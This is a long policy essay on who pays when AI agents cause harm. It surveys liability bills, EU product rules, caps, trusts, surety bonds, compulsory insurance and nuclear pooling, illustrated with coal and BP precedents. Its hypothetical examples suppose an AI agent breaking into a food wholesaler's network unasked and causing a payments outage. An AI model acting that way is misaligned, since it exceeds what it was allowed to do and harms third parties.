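The Future of Life Institute's bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any 12 months. The payments outage would probably qualify, but the wholesaler's break-in would not unless the same model did similar damage elsewhere. If only repair costs counted as property damage, it would take 500 such break-ins in a year to reach $1 billion.

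The bill therefore makes proof easiest for the largest losses, which a startup is least able to pay. Its key provisions do not require developers to hold insurance or set money aside. The bill would make victims of the outage more likely to receive some payment, but they would still collect at most 20 cents on the dollar.

The bill could also make more money available to victims by making all the frontier developers that contributed to a model jointly and severally liable. Victims could then collect the whole sum from any of them. Suppose a startup with a $5 billion reserve built its agent on a model from Google. Victims could claim any damages the reserve didn't cover from Google, which could then seek a contribution from the startup. But the bill exempts infrastructure providers and the businesses that deploy agents, so even a rich cloud company would owe nothing if it only rented computing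 power to the startup.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) has also drafted a state bill that would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. The bill would remove one of the wholesaler's difficulties, but the wholesaler would still have to prove a defect.

The AI LEAD Act would do the same for AI systems generally under federal law. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. If the developer is insolvent, the business that deployed the system may have to pay in its place, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. This directly addresses seller default, and it would help the wholesaler a great deal if the travel company was a large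 airline group but very little if it was a three-person agency. The deployer could seek reimbursement from the developer, but only as one more creditor of a bankrupt company.

The AI LEAD Act would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. A retailer that lost $5 million under a contract capping the developer's liability at $300,000 could then claim much more. A solvent developer would pay the retailer more, but if the accident had bankrupted the developer, the retailer's extra money would come mainly from what other victims would have received.

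The federal proposal that best fits the break-in is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R). The sponsors published an outline on November 19, 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The wholesaler is a third party, and nobody asked the agent to break in, but much would depend on how courts interpreted "unintended". If the travel company had told the agent to get the prices by any means necessary, the developer could argue that its customer had invited the break-in.

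Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. The draft would not override stronger state laws, and neither would the two rival federal bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, so a victim could still rely on a state's strict liability law if a state adopted one.

### The European Union's new rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, so most models already on sale will stay under the 1985 rules unless their developers substantially modify them.

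The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. A developer can rebut these presumptions. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) sees such reforms as a sign that lawmakers now recognise how hard it is for people harmed by AI to obtain evidence.

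However, only individuals can claim under the directive. If the agent had deleted someone's family photographs from the wholesaler's server, that person could claim, but the wholesaler could not. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for both businesses and individuals to prove negligence, but the EU never adopted it. A European wholesaler would therefore have to rely on its own country's law.

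Under the directive, an individual harmed by a product from outside the EU can sue its importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative as well as the manufacturer. Where several companies are liable, each owes the full amount. The directive also stops countries from capping a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products. The 1985 rules had allowed caps of €70 million or more. Removing the cap helps people with claims against Google much more than people with claims against a startup that goes bankrupt.

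### Relying on the law that already exists

The Trump administration supports existing liability law, which has the advantage that courts can start work on a case immediately, without waiting for Congress to agree on thresholds and definitions. Eastland reports that Trump has also said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. But the Department acts for the government, so the wholesaler would still need its own claim.

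Ben Hayum, a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that the law is not yet clear on whether developers have a duty to stop their models from contributing to harm. The federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue over unauthorised access to a computer, but the access generally has to be intentional, and neither the developer nor the travel company intended this break-in. The Act also rules out claims for negligent software design.

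A Senate discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would fill part of this gap. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the bill would give developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. The wholesaler would then have a better chance of showing that the developer owed it a duty, but would still have to prove the developer was careless.

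The administration no longer relies on liability alone. Its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. An audit doesn't itself make a developer owe a victim compensation, but it could make a negligence claim much stronger, for example if the auditor had warned the developer about agents using leaked passwords.

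### Shields for developers

Illinois considered moving in the opposite direction. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage to property rights. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, such as breaking into a network.

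To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report. It lost the protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it had only been careless. A careless developer could have owed $900 million if its agent destroyed $900 million of property, but nothing if the agent destroyed $1 billion. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, liability becomes stricter at the same $1 billion threshold.

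Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that people harmed by highly dangerous activities do not usually have to prove intent or recklessness. Weil objected that developers would get near-total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

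The bill did not pass. The official record, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate repeatedly extended the bill's deadline and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026. The legislature passed a different bill that month. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that the new law requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and undergo yearly independent audits.

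Under Dean Ball's proposal, developers would have to do more in exchange for narrower protection. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests that governments authorise competing private bodies to certify developers that volunteer and meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (claims for harm outside a contract) when customers caused the harm by misusing the developers' models.

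Ball mainly argues that much of the necessary safety work, such as making models resist manipulation and watching for illicit requests, is work only developers can do. Protection from lawsuits rewards them for doing it before anyone is hurt. Ball also expects private bodies to adapt faster than a central regulator, and includes safeguards to stop them from competing by lowering their standards.

The wholesaler would lose its claim against a certified developer if the travel company had ordered the break-in. It would keep the claim if the agent had acted on its own, because that is not misuse by a customer. Losing the claim could be serious for victims of criminals, since the criminal may be untraceable or have no money. These victims would be better off only if certification prevented enough attacks to make up for the lost claims.

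Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would shield AI developers from some liability while leaving victims someone else to sue. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes it as the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield with a transparency mandate. According to PYMNTS, the shield applies only when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use the AI, and the developer must publish a model card and key design specifications. A patient harmed by a doctor's use of AI could still sue the doctor, who usually has malpractice insurance. That insurance may be more reliable than a startup's promise when the claim is modest. But if the same model repeated an error in thousands of clinics, the patients would have no claim against the company best placed to prevent it.

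IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require audits of AI developers every six months and shield the auditors from liability. The shield could persuade more firms to conduct audits, but it would remove a possible source of compensation when a careless audit contributed to an accident.

### Insurability, investment and caps

Supporters of caps argue that no insurer can cover an unlimited debt and that few investors will risk one. The first argument is weakened by the fact that an insurer can limit its own exposure in the policy. If a developer owes $50 billion and its insurer has promised $1 billion, the insurer pays $1 billion whether or not the law caps the developer's debt. A legal cap mainly protects the developer's owners and lenders. Tran suggests that stricter liability and private insurance can work together, because an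 insurer could pay victims without first determining which company in a long chain was at fault.

A liability cap can sometimes leave more money for victims by keeping the developer in business. In the payments outage, the developer's assets sold for $10 billion and victims collected $4 billion. If the developer could avoid bankruptcy and the running business was worth $18 billion, it would have $9 billion left after $4 billion for lenders with collateral and $5 billion for suppliers and bondholders.

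| Cap on victims' claims | Result | Victims collect |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bankruptcy and sale of assets | $4 billion |
| $8 billion | Investors rescue the business | $8 billion |
| $3 billion | Investors rescue the business | $3 billion |

With a cap of $8 billion, investors could pay the victims and still own a business worth $1 billion more than its debts. A $3 billion cap would benefit the investors but leave the victims worse off than in bankruptcy. A legislature would have to set the cap years before anyone knew what the business would be worth after an accident.

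Bankruptcy might also raise more than the sale in the first row. If the court kept the business running, $13 billion would remain after paying lenders $4 billion and spending $1 billion on the proceedings. Victims would be owed four fifths of that, or $10.4 billion, which is more than under either cap. They might have to take much of it in shares, as PG&E's fire victims did.

If a liability cap persuades investors to provide more cash, the developer may have a larger reserve when claims arrive, or it may have spent the money on chips. Nuclear liability law pairs its caps with duties to secure funds for victims, whereas SB 3444 would have removed developers' debt to victims without requiring them to set aside any money.

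Anthropic and some policy researchers would keep ordinary liability even for developers that obey new safety rules. Anthropic (2026) recommends that compliance with a federal regime not confer immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a blueprint for governing frontier AI, argues that liability for severe harm would attach consequences to a developer's other obligations. It adds that the blueprint states such liability only as a principle, which lawmakers would still have to turn into a workable standard.

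Strict liability could also change which products exist. Kahn warns that it might not work, might curtail open source AI, and might push developers into their customers' businesses. The open source problem is clearest in the Future of Life Institute's bill, which makes a developer that publishes a model's weights strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by other people's modified versions. Such a developer often earns nothing from those versions and cannot recall them. Similarly, a developer that must pay for accidents at a travel company it doesn't control may prefer to sell holidays itself.

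### What a state can recover

If an agent damages a state's own computers, the state is in much the same position as the wholesaler. It can claim repair costs if it proves what the relevant law requires. Australia, for example, could try to recover the cost of repairing its Medicare portal this way.

Emergency costs are harder to recover in the United States. Many American courts follow a rule that a government cannot charge a careless company for ordinary public services such as police and fire protection, because taxpayers already fund them. In 1983, a federal appeals court applied this rule and held that a railway did not have to repay Flagstaff, Arizona, for evacuating people after railway cars carrying liquefied petroleum gas derailed. Legislatures can make exceptions, and California lets public agencies recover the cost of fighting fires that someone started negligently. A similar law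 for AI accidents would make negligent developers liable for emergency costs that they often do not owe today.

States can also sue on behalf of their residents to protect their health and economic welfare. American courts allow these suits when the harm affects a substantial part of the population, but they often refuse to award the state damages that residents could claim for themselves, although a statute can authorize such awards. The AI LEAD Act would let federal and state attorneys general bring civil actions, and the Future of Life Institute's bill would let them seek penalties. Unless the law or a court directs otherwise, money that a state wins may go into its general budget.

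If the developer is bankrupt, public claims can reduce what private victims receive. If the state spent $5 billion on the payments outage and had a right to recover it, claims on the $5 billion reserve would rise from $25 billion to $30 billion, and the businesses would collect $3.3 billion instead of $4 billion. Penalties do less harm to other claimants because, in an American liquidation, fines and punitive damages are paid only after ordinary unsecured claims.

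### Suing a foreign developer

A victim may have to win a case in one country and collect the money in another. The owner of the hacked German website could normally sue OpenAI in Germany, under German law, because the damage occurred there. If OpenAI refused to pay and had too few assets in Germany, the owner would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. California generally enforces foreign judgments that award compensation, but its statute excludes fines, so the owner could collect compensation there even if a German regulator could not collect a fine.

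Liability is less certain when a local company builds on a foreign model. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that uses one of Meta's open models for a medical chatbot. Patients who receive dangerous advice can sue the local firm relatively easily, but it may have less money than Meta, and it is unsettled whether Meta would owe them anything.

An American harmed by an agent built on a Chinese open model might win a judgment against the developer and collect very little. The developer may have no American assets, and an American court may lack authority over a company that only published a model for anyone to download. The AI LEAD Act would let the victim sue the deployer when the developer is beyond the court's reach. If the agent that attacked the food wholesaler was built on such a model, the travel company could owe the whole $8 million and have little chance of recovering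 it from the developer in China.

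## Setting money aside before the harm: bonds, trusts and compulsory insurance

A judgment against a distant or bankrupt developer is worth much more if someone else already holds the money. Before coal companies start mining, American law makes them provide financial assurance, which is money or a third party's guarantee to cover a duty they might later be unable to meet. A legislature could require the same of AI developers before they train or sell a powerful model, while investors are still willing to pay for the assurance.

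### Who holds the money and when they pay

The table compares five arrangements for a requirement of $20 billion. The costs are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Who holds the money | What triggers payment | If the developer goes bankrupt | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in trust | An independent trustee | A settlement, award or judgment | The money stays in the trust | $1.2 billion |
| Surety bond | A surety company | The developer's failure to pay | The surety still owes the money | $600 million |
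| Letter of credit | A bank | A demand with the documents the letter specifies | The bank still owes the money | $400 million |
| Minimum capital | The developer | The developer's ordinary debts | All creditors compete for it | Up to $1.2 billion |
| Compulsory liability insurance | An insurer | The developer's liability for a loss the policy covers | The insurer still owes the money | $360 million |

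Money in an irrevocable trust for victims no longer belongs to the developer, so a bankruptcy court generally can't divide it among lenders and suppliers. Courts can sometimes reverse transfers that a company made shortly before it failed, which is one reason to fund a trust long before an accident. The drawback is that if investors want a return of 10 percent and the trust earns 4 percent, the trust costs the developer 6 percent of the money in it each year.

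A surety company promises to pay if the developer doesn't. Unlike an insurer, it can then demand its money back from the developer, so it often asks for collateral. Insurance Journal's *The Tiny Insurance Company* (2022) profiles Indemnity National, a small American surety that collected $61.6 million in premiums in 2021 and backed at least $2 billion of coal bonds. Dividing the premiums by the value of the bonds gives a price of at most about 3 percent a year, which the table applies to an AI developer. A surety might well charge more for a risk it knew less about.

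A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay on demand. The table uses an assumed fee of 2 percent. These letters often last a year and renew automatically unless the bank gives notice that it won't renew, which it would probably do as soon as the developer looked financially weak. The letter should therefore let the victims' representative draw the whole sum if the bank gives that notice and the developer finds no replacement.

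A minimum capital rule can stop a developer from paying its cash out to shareholders, but it gives victims no special claim to that cash. Insurance gives victims a claim to the insurance money, although an exclusion in the policy can release the insurer. The insurance cost in the table is for the illustrative developer with a 5 percent chance of causing harm each year. An insurer covering the first $20 billion of any harm would expect to pay $240 million a year, and the cost in the table is that amount plus a 50 percent loading.

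### What $20 billion adds to the illustrative promise

That developer might cause harm of $1 billion, $20 billion or $200 billion. Its $40 billion reserve falls to $8 billion after a $20 billion harm and to $2 billion after a $200 billion harm. Its unsecured promise covers 27 percent of the expected loss.

To put $20 billion in trust, the developer uses its $16 billion of cash and raises another $4 billion while investors are still interested. The rest of its normal reserve is money it expects from investors later, which disappears after a large harm. Victims can then collect only what is in the trust, but that is $20 billion instead of $8 billion or $2 billion.

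| Arrangement | Paid after $20 billion of harm | Paid after $200 billion of harm | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsecured promise | $8 billion | $2 billion | 27% |
| $20 billion of minimum capital, in cash | $12 billion | $6 billion | 37% |
| $20 billion in trust | $20 billion | $20 billion | 57% |
| $20 billion policy from an outside insurer | $20 billion | $22 billion | 58% |
| The same policy, if the insurer pays half after the largest harm | $20 billion | $12 billion | 55% |

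All five arrangements pay the $1 billion harm in full. A surety bond or letter of credit backed by $20 billion of the developer's own cash would give the same result as the trust. Minimum capital pays much less because the developer spends part of the money on its own losses after the accident, and lenders take another part.

With an outside policy, the developer still has its own reserve, ignoring the premium, but the reserve adds only $2 billion in the one case where the policy is too small. If the insurer could pay only half of what it owed after the largest harm, the overall figure would fall by just 2 or 3 percentage points, but the victims of that harm would receive a total of $12 billion instead of $22 billion.

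### Coal companies that guaranteed their own clean-up

Since 1977, American coal companies have had to restore the land they mine and guarantee the cost in advance. The law lets states accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay, without collateral or an outside guarantor. To qualify, a company needed a history of solvency and had to pass one of three financial tests. The easiest test for a large company was a net worth of at least $10 million. Its self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the United States.

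The three largest coal companies, Peabody, Arch and Alpha, all filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) puts their self-bonds at about $2 billion, and *Now is the time to end self bonding*, by WORC, a network of campaign groups in the western states, puts them at $2.3 billion. Regulators had judged the companies by accounts that showed their past financial health. A state also might not know how much a company had already self-bonded in other states, so it could not easily enforce the rule limiting self-bonds to a quarter of a company's net worth.

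Wyoming recognized the risk in one case but could do little about it. In 2015, the state decided that a mine operator no longer qualified for self-bonding and ordered it to replace its $411 million self-bond. The operator went bankrupt before doing so. Wyoming let it keep mining because income from the mine was the most likely source of money for the clean-up. In return for delaying enforcement, the state got a high-priority claim to $61 million, about 15 percent of the self-bond, if the company was liquidated. The operator replaced the self-bond roughly 17 months after the order.

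Outside guarantors also want to avoid a company that has lost its right to self-bond. Alpha's shares had fallen nearly 85 percent in the year to June 2015, according to Insurance Journal's *Alpha Mining Faces Surety Bond Challenge Due to Finances* (2015). The chief lawyer of the sureties' trade association said that miners short of cash would struggle to obtain surety bonds or offer collateral.

The public was lucky with the clean-up costs, because all three companies reorganised and by October 2017 each had replaced its self-bonds or was about to. But a public fund was left to pay benefits for miners with black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust. GAO found in a later report that Alpha, Patriot Coal and James River Coal, which had insured themselves, had provided $27.4 million of collateral when they went bankrupt. That covered about 3 percent of the estimated $865 million in benefits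 they left to the fund.

Outside guarantors can fail too. GAO's *The Availability of Reclamation Bonds for Surface Coal Mining* (1989) reports that six sureties became insolvent between 1985 and 1987, and mine operators had to replace about 1,300 bonds worth $50 million. In a later case, Alabama had collected only $127,000 of $760,000 in bonds from a failed surety by May 2017.

The surety Indemnity National backed about two thirds of West Virginia's coal bonds when one of its clients, which owned dozens of defunct mines, ran out of cash in 2020. The state could have drawn on $115 million of bonds, almost all from Indemnity. But its mining regulator told a judge that the client's bankruptcy might bankrupt Indemnity too, and persuaded the judge to appoint a receiver instead. The chief executive of Indemnity's parent company told reporters that Indemnity would have survived. A surety that guaranteed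 several AI developers would be in a similar position, because one accident could weaken all of its clients.

### Why a bond in the developer's own shares fails

A developer valued at $200 billion might offer $20 billion of its own shares as a bond to avoid setting aside cash. Shareholders are paid last in a bankruptcy, and the illustrative developer can't pay its debts in full after either of the larger harms, so its shares should then be worth nothing. After the $1 billion harm the shares would still be valuable, but the developer could pay that claim in cash anyway. The promise would therefore still cover 27 percent of expected loss.

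PG&E's fire victims eventually got good value for their shares, but PG&E was still the only electricity company most of its customers could use, whereas a developer's customers can leave within weeks. If a clause required the developer to add collateral whenever its share price fell, the developer would owe the most collateral when it was least able to provide it, as AIG did under its swap contracts.

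The developer's own debt has the same fault as its shares, and shares in rival AI companies have a milder version, since one accident could hurt them all. Short-term government bonds are much safer collateral, but they earn less, so developers would prefer to offer something else.

### BP's $20 billion trust

BP arranged its guarantee after the harm happened. An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on April 20, 2010 caused an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and in June BP agreed to put $20 billion into a trust. *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Trust* (2010), the trust's founding agreement, required BP to pay in $3 billion in August, another $2 billion by the end of the year, and $1.25 billion a quarter through 2013. BP could not revoke the trust or use the money for fines. The money was for damages and for state and local response costs.

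At first, most of the $20 billion was only another promise, so the agreement secured it with income from BP's American oil and gas. If the value of this collateral fell below what BP still owed the trust, BP had to add more. If BP missed a payment and did not make it within ten business days, the trustees could demand the whole balance and seize the collateral. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Associate Attorney General Tom Perrelli on Deepwater Horizon Escrow Fund* had called for protection in case something happened to the BP subsidiary that set up the trust.

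On October 1, BP (2010) announced that it had pledged royalties from several Gulf oil fields, up to the $17 billion it still owed the trust. This collateral had some wrong-way risk, because a second spill or a long ban on drilling could have reduced the royalties. But the fields were already producing, and demand for oil did not depend on BP's reputation. An AI developer whose best model had just caused a disaster might have nothing comparable to pledge.

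Claimants dealt with an independent administrator, Kenneth Feinberg, who had run the compensation fund for the September 11 attacks. Feinberg's office took over claims from individuals and businesses on August 23 and had paid $806 million on more than 44,000 of them by October 1. Courts are much slower and more expensive. Shavell cites a 2002 survey in which victims in the American tort system received only 42 percent of what defendants paid, while lawyers received much of the rest.

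The White House's *Fact Sheet* called the trust "neither a floor nor a ceiling on liability", so people who wanted more could still sue. BP's total bill, including the clean-up and penalties, eventually passed $60 billion, so the trust covered less than a third of it and the rest depended on BP staying solvent. The trust also held nothing for the first three and a half months. If BP had failed in that time, claimants would have been ordinary unsecured creditors.

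### How large the requirement should be

Coal regulators estimate the cost of restoring a mine, require a guarantee for that amount, and review it when the mining plan changes. GAO counted more than 450 guarantees that states or the federal regulator claimed between mid-2007 and mid-2016 because a company had not finished restoring a mine. The money was enough in about 52 percent of cases and too little in about 22 percent, and the authorities did not yet know whether it would be enough in the rest. West Virginia supplements small bonds with a tax on coal. Its bonds have historically covered only a tenth of the actual cost of clean-up, according to West Virginia University (2024).

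A regulator that asks for more money later may not get it. Utah told one operator to add $195,000 to a guarantee of $445,000, but the company had already filed for bankruptcy and never provided the increase. The amount a developer must set aside should therefore rise before each large increase in risk, such as the release of a much more capable model, rather than after the first accident.

For an AI developer, the calculation starts with a range of possible harms and the reserve that would remain after each. In the illustrative example, trusts of different sizes would pay the following:

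| Trust | Paid after $20 billion of harm | Paid after $200 billion of harm | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $8 billion | $5 billion | 28% |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | 33% |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | 57% |
| $30 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion | 60% |

The $5 billion trust adds very little because victims would have received most of that money anyway. It would add more if suppliers and bondholders had a claim on the reserve. Increasing the trust from $10 billion to $20 billion raises expected payments by $100 million a year, while the next $10 billion raises them by $10 million. Each $10 billion increase costs the developer 6 percent, or $600 million a year, so there is little reason to go beyond $20 billion.

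Setting aside even $20 billion in cash costs $1.2 billion a year and adds $126 million to victims' expected compensation, so it is hard to justify on average payments alone. A legislature might still require it, because averages don't reflect how badly an unpaid loss can hurt someone, and because the owners may take more care with more of their money at stake. A smaller trust with insurance above it would probably be cheaper, since an insurer can use the same capital to cover storms, fires and other unrelated risks. But insurers might not offer a developer anything close to $20 billion in coverage.

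In Shavell's model, the best minimum requirement for a company's own assets is always lower than the harm it might cause. A requirement keeps out companies that would take too little care, but it also keeps out some whose products are worth more than the harm they risk. If a legislature lowers the requirement slightly from the full harm, the companies this lets in could still pay for almost all the harm they might cause. They therefore have nearly the right incentives, and the useful ones among them bring a clear gain.

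Shavell assumes that care affects the chance of an accident and not its size. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assume that care affects the size and not the chance, and find that banning anyone who could not pay in full from the activity can be best. Precautions with AI agents can affect both chance and size. Better training may prevent a break-in, and a limit on how many copies run at once may reduce the damage if one happens.

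### When compulsory insurance weakens care

Insurance can pay victims more and still make accidents more likely. In the earlier example based on Shavell's work, a company with $30 billion would not spend $2 billion on care to halve the 10 percent chance of a $100 billion accident. Suppose a law requires the company's assets and insurance together to cover the $100 billion.

If the insurer can see how careful the company is and sets the premium accordingly, the company's expected cost, counting both the premium and the assets it might lose, is $10 billion without the care and $7 billion with it. The company therefore spends the $2 billion on care. Shavell proves that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement does better than the best requirement for assets alone.

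The law can make a company less careful if the insurer can't observe how careful it is. A company with $42 billion and no insurance would spend the $2 billion on care, because halving the risk saves it $2.1 billion on average. Under the law, it has to buy about $64 billion of cover. The insurer expects it to be careless and charges $6.4 billion, which leaves the company with less than $36 billion to lose in an accident. Care would then save it only $1.8 billion on average, so it wouldn't spend the $2 billion. Charging the premium for a careful company, about $3 billion, wouldn't solve the problem. The company would have $39 billion left, and care would still save it slightly less than $2 billion.

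Victims of an accident would then receive the full $100 billion instead of $42 billion, but the accident would be twice as likely. Requiring only assets avoids this effect, and Shavell shows that it can be better policy when insurers know little about their customers' conduct.

Insurance can make a rich company less careful too. If a company with $200 billion in assets bought an $80 billion policy against the same accident, it would stand to lose $20 billion instead of $100 billion. Under the rules Shavell studies, a company with enough assets does not have to buy insurance.

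Shavell argues that the case for any such requirement is weaker when a company's victims are its own customers, because customers who know about a risk will pay less for the product. People who have no contract with the company therefore have the most to gain from compulsory cover.

### Insurers instead of auditors chosen by developers

Several American proposals would have government-licensed private auditors check developers' safety. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire one, and Connecticut has passed a law for a trial with up to five. Developers would typically choose and pay their own auditors. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares these auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated and so had a reason to be lenient.

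Weil would instead make developers buy liability insurance and let the insurer assess them. The insurer has a reason to assess risk accurately, because it pays more in claims if it underestimates the risk and loses the customer if it overestimates it. The insurer could hire the same experts an auditor would. The government would set the minimum cover and check that the insurer was solvent, and could do both without judging a model's safety.

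Policies would cover a developer's whole business for a year at a time. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights, would lead the insurer to reassess the risk. The insurer would charge more when it had little evidence, so developers would have a reason to make their systems easier to examine. Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, the American product testing organisation, which began in 1894 with support from fire insurers who needed to know which electrical equipment was safe.

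Weil limits the argument to what private capital can pay for. An insurer with $20 billion at stake loses the same $20 billion whether the harm is $20 billion or $200 billion. In Weil's illustrative example, the largest harm accounts for almost half of the expected loss but only $20 million of the insurer's $240 million in expected claims, so the premium would hardly reflect it. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the most extreme risks.

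Compulsory insurance also depends on the liability rules behind it. Weil and Arnold point out that if developers aren't liable for a harm, premiums won't reflect the risk of that harm. Under a liability shield like the one Illinois considered, a developer could hold a $20 billion policy that paid nothing after the worst accidents.

A mandate also has to specify who can act as the insurer. A large company can insure itself through a captive, a subsidiary that covers its parent. If the captive's main asset is a loan to its parent, the policy is no safer than a coal company's self-bond. Trout would not allow captives that insure only their owner to satisfy the mandate, and would limit the mandate to catastrophic risks.

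### The objection from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers would make AI safer. In 2012, American officials hoped that insurers would improve computer security by collecting data on attacks, working out which precautions prevented them, and giving discounts to companies that adopted those precautions. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that this largely failed. Most cyber insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so companies could hardly lower their premiums by spending more on security.

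Cyber insurers had little data, because companies rarely had to report attacks and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. Insurers relied on long questionnaires to assess customers. A company could truthfully answer, for instance, that it used encryption, even if the encryption was badly set up. Insurers that asked for closer inspection risked losing business to less demanding rivals.

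Some cyber insurers reduced the cost of lawsuits instead of the number of attacks. According to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), these insurers brought in lawyers soon after an attack to keep evidence out of later court cases. The lawyers sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, so the insurers learned less from their claims. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same from insurers that cover AI and would rather have the government require incident reports, audits and tests.

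Insurers now seem to be in a similar position with AI, because they cannot observe what Shavell calls care. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the controls those customers describe exist.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on some essential controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. Testing AI systems by deliberately attacking them is also fairly cheap, whereas nobody could test a nuclear reactor that way. Trout, whose employer hopes to profit from this market, nonetheless agrees that insurers won't improve safety without government help. To stop insurers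 from investing in lawyers instead of safety, Trout favours disclosure rules and liability without proof of fault.

Trout also argues that insurers have priced rare disasters well when they knew they were covering them. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which proved roughly right. A government report had put the figure at one in every 20,000 years. This is encouraging, but reactors changed slowly, whereas an insurer may have to price an AI model only a few months old.

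Even a premium that doesn't depend on how careful a company is can prevent some harm, because it rises with the scale of the company's activity. Without insurance, the company with $30 billion would release its model carelessly for a profit of $5 billion. If it had to insure the full harm at the rate for a careless company, its expected cost would be $10 billion and it would cancel the release. But it would also cancel a release expected to earn $8 billion, which would have been worthwhile with proper care.

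Schwarcz and Wolff object mainly on safety grounds, and they accept that insurance helps companies cover the cost of incidents. A solvent insurer still pays victims even if it sets premiums crudely. The objection may also apply less to frontier developers than to the thousands of ordinary businesses that buy cyber insurance. A thorough inspection might save a shop only $1,000 on a $5,000 premium. The company with $30 billion would save $3 billion by proving to its insurer that it took care, enough to pay for a great deal of inspection.

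## Pools, catastrophe bonds and state guarantees

Even an insurer that inspects a developer thoroughly can promise only a limited amount. Trout's rough limit of $20 billion for one company is a tenth of the largest harm in the illustrative example, and the rest would have to come from other developers, investors or taxpayers. American nuclear power companies already have to pay for one another's accidents, and several proposals for AI borrow from that scheme.

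### How nuclear operators pay for one another's accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the owner of a reactor pay for harm to the public, up to a limit. After a severe release of radiation, the owner also loses most of its legal defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* give the current amounts for one accident:

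| Layer | Who pays | When the money comes in | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurers | Owners pay premiums every year | $500 million |
| Deferred premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | After the accident, at up to $24.7 million per reactor a year | $15.0 billion |
| 5 percent surcharge | The same owners | If the first two layers may not be enough | About $750 million |
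| Anything more | Nobody has to pay | If Congress approves it | No set amount |

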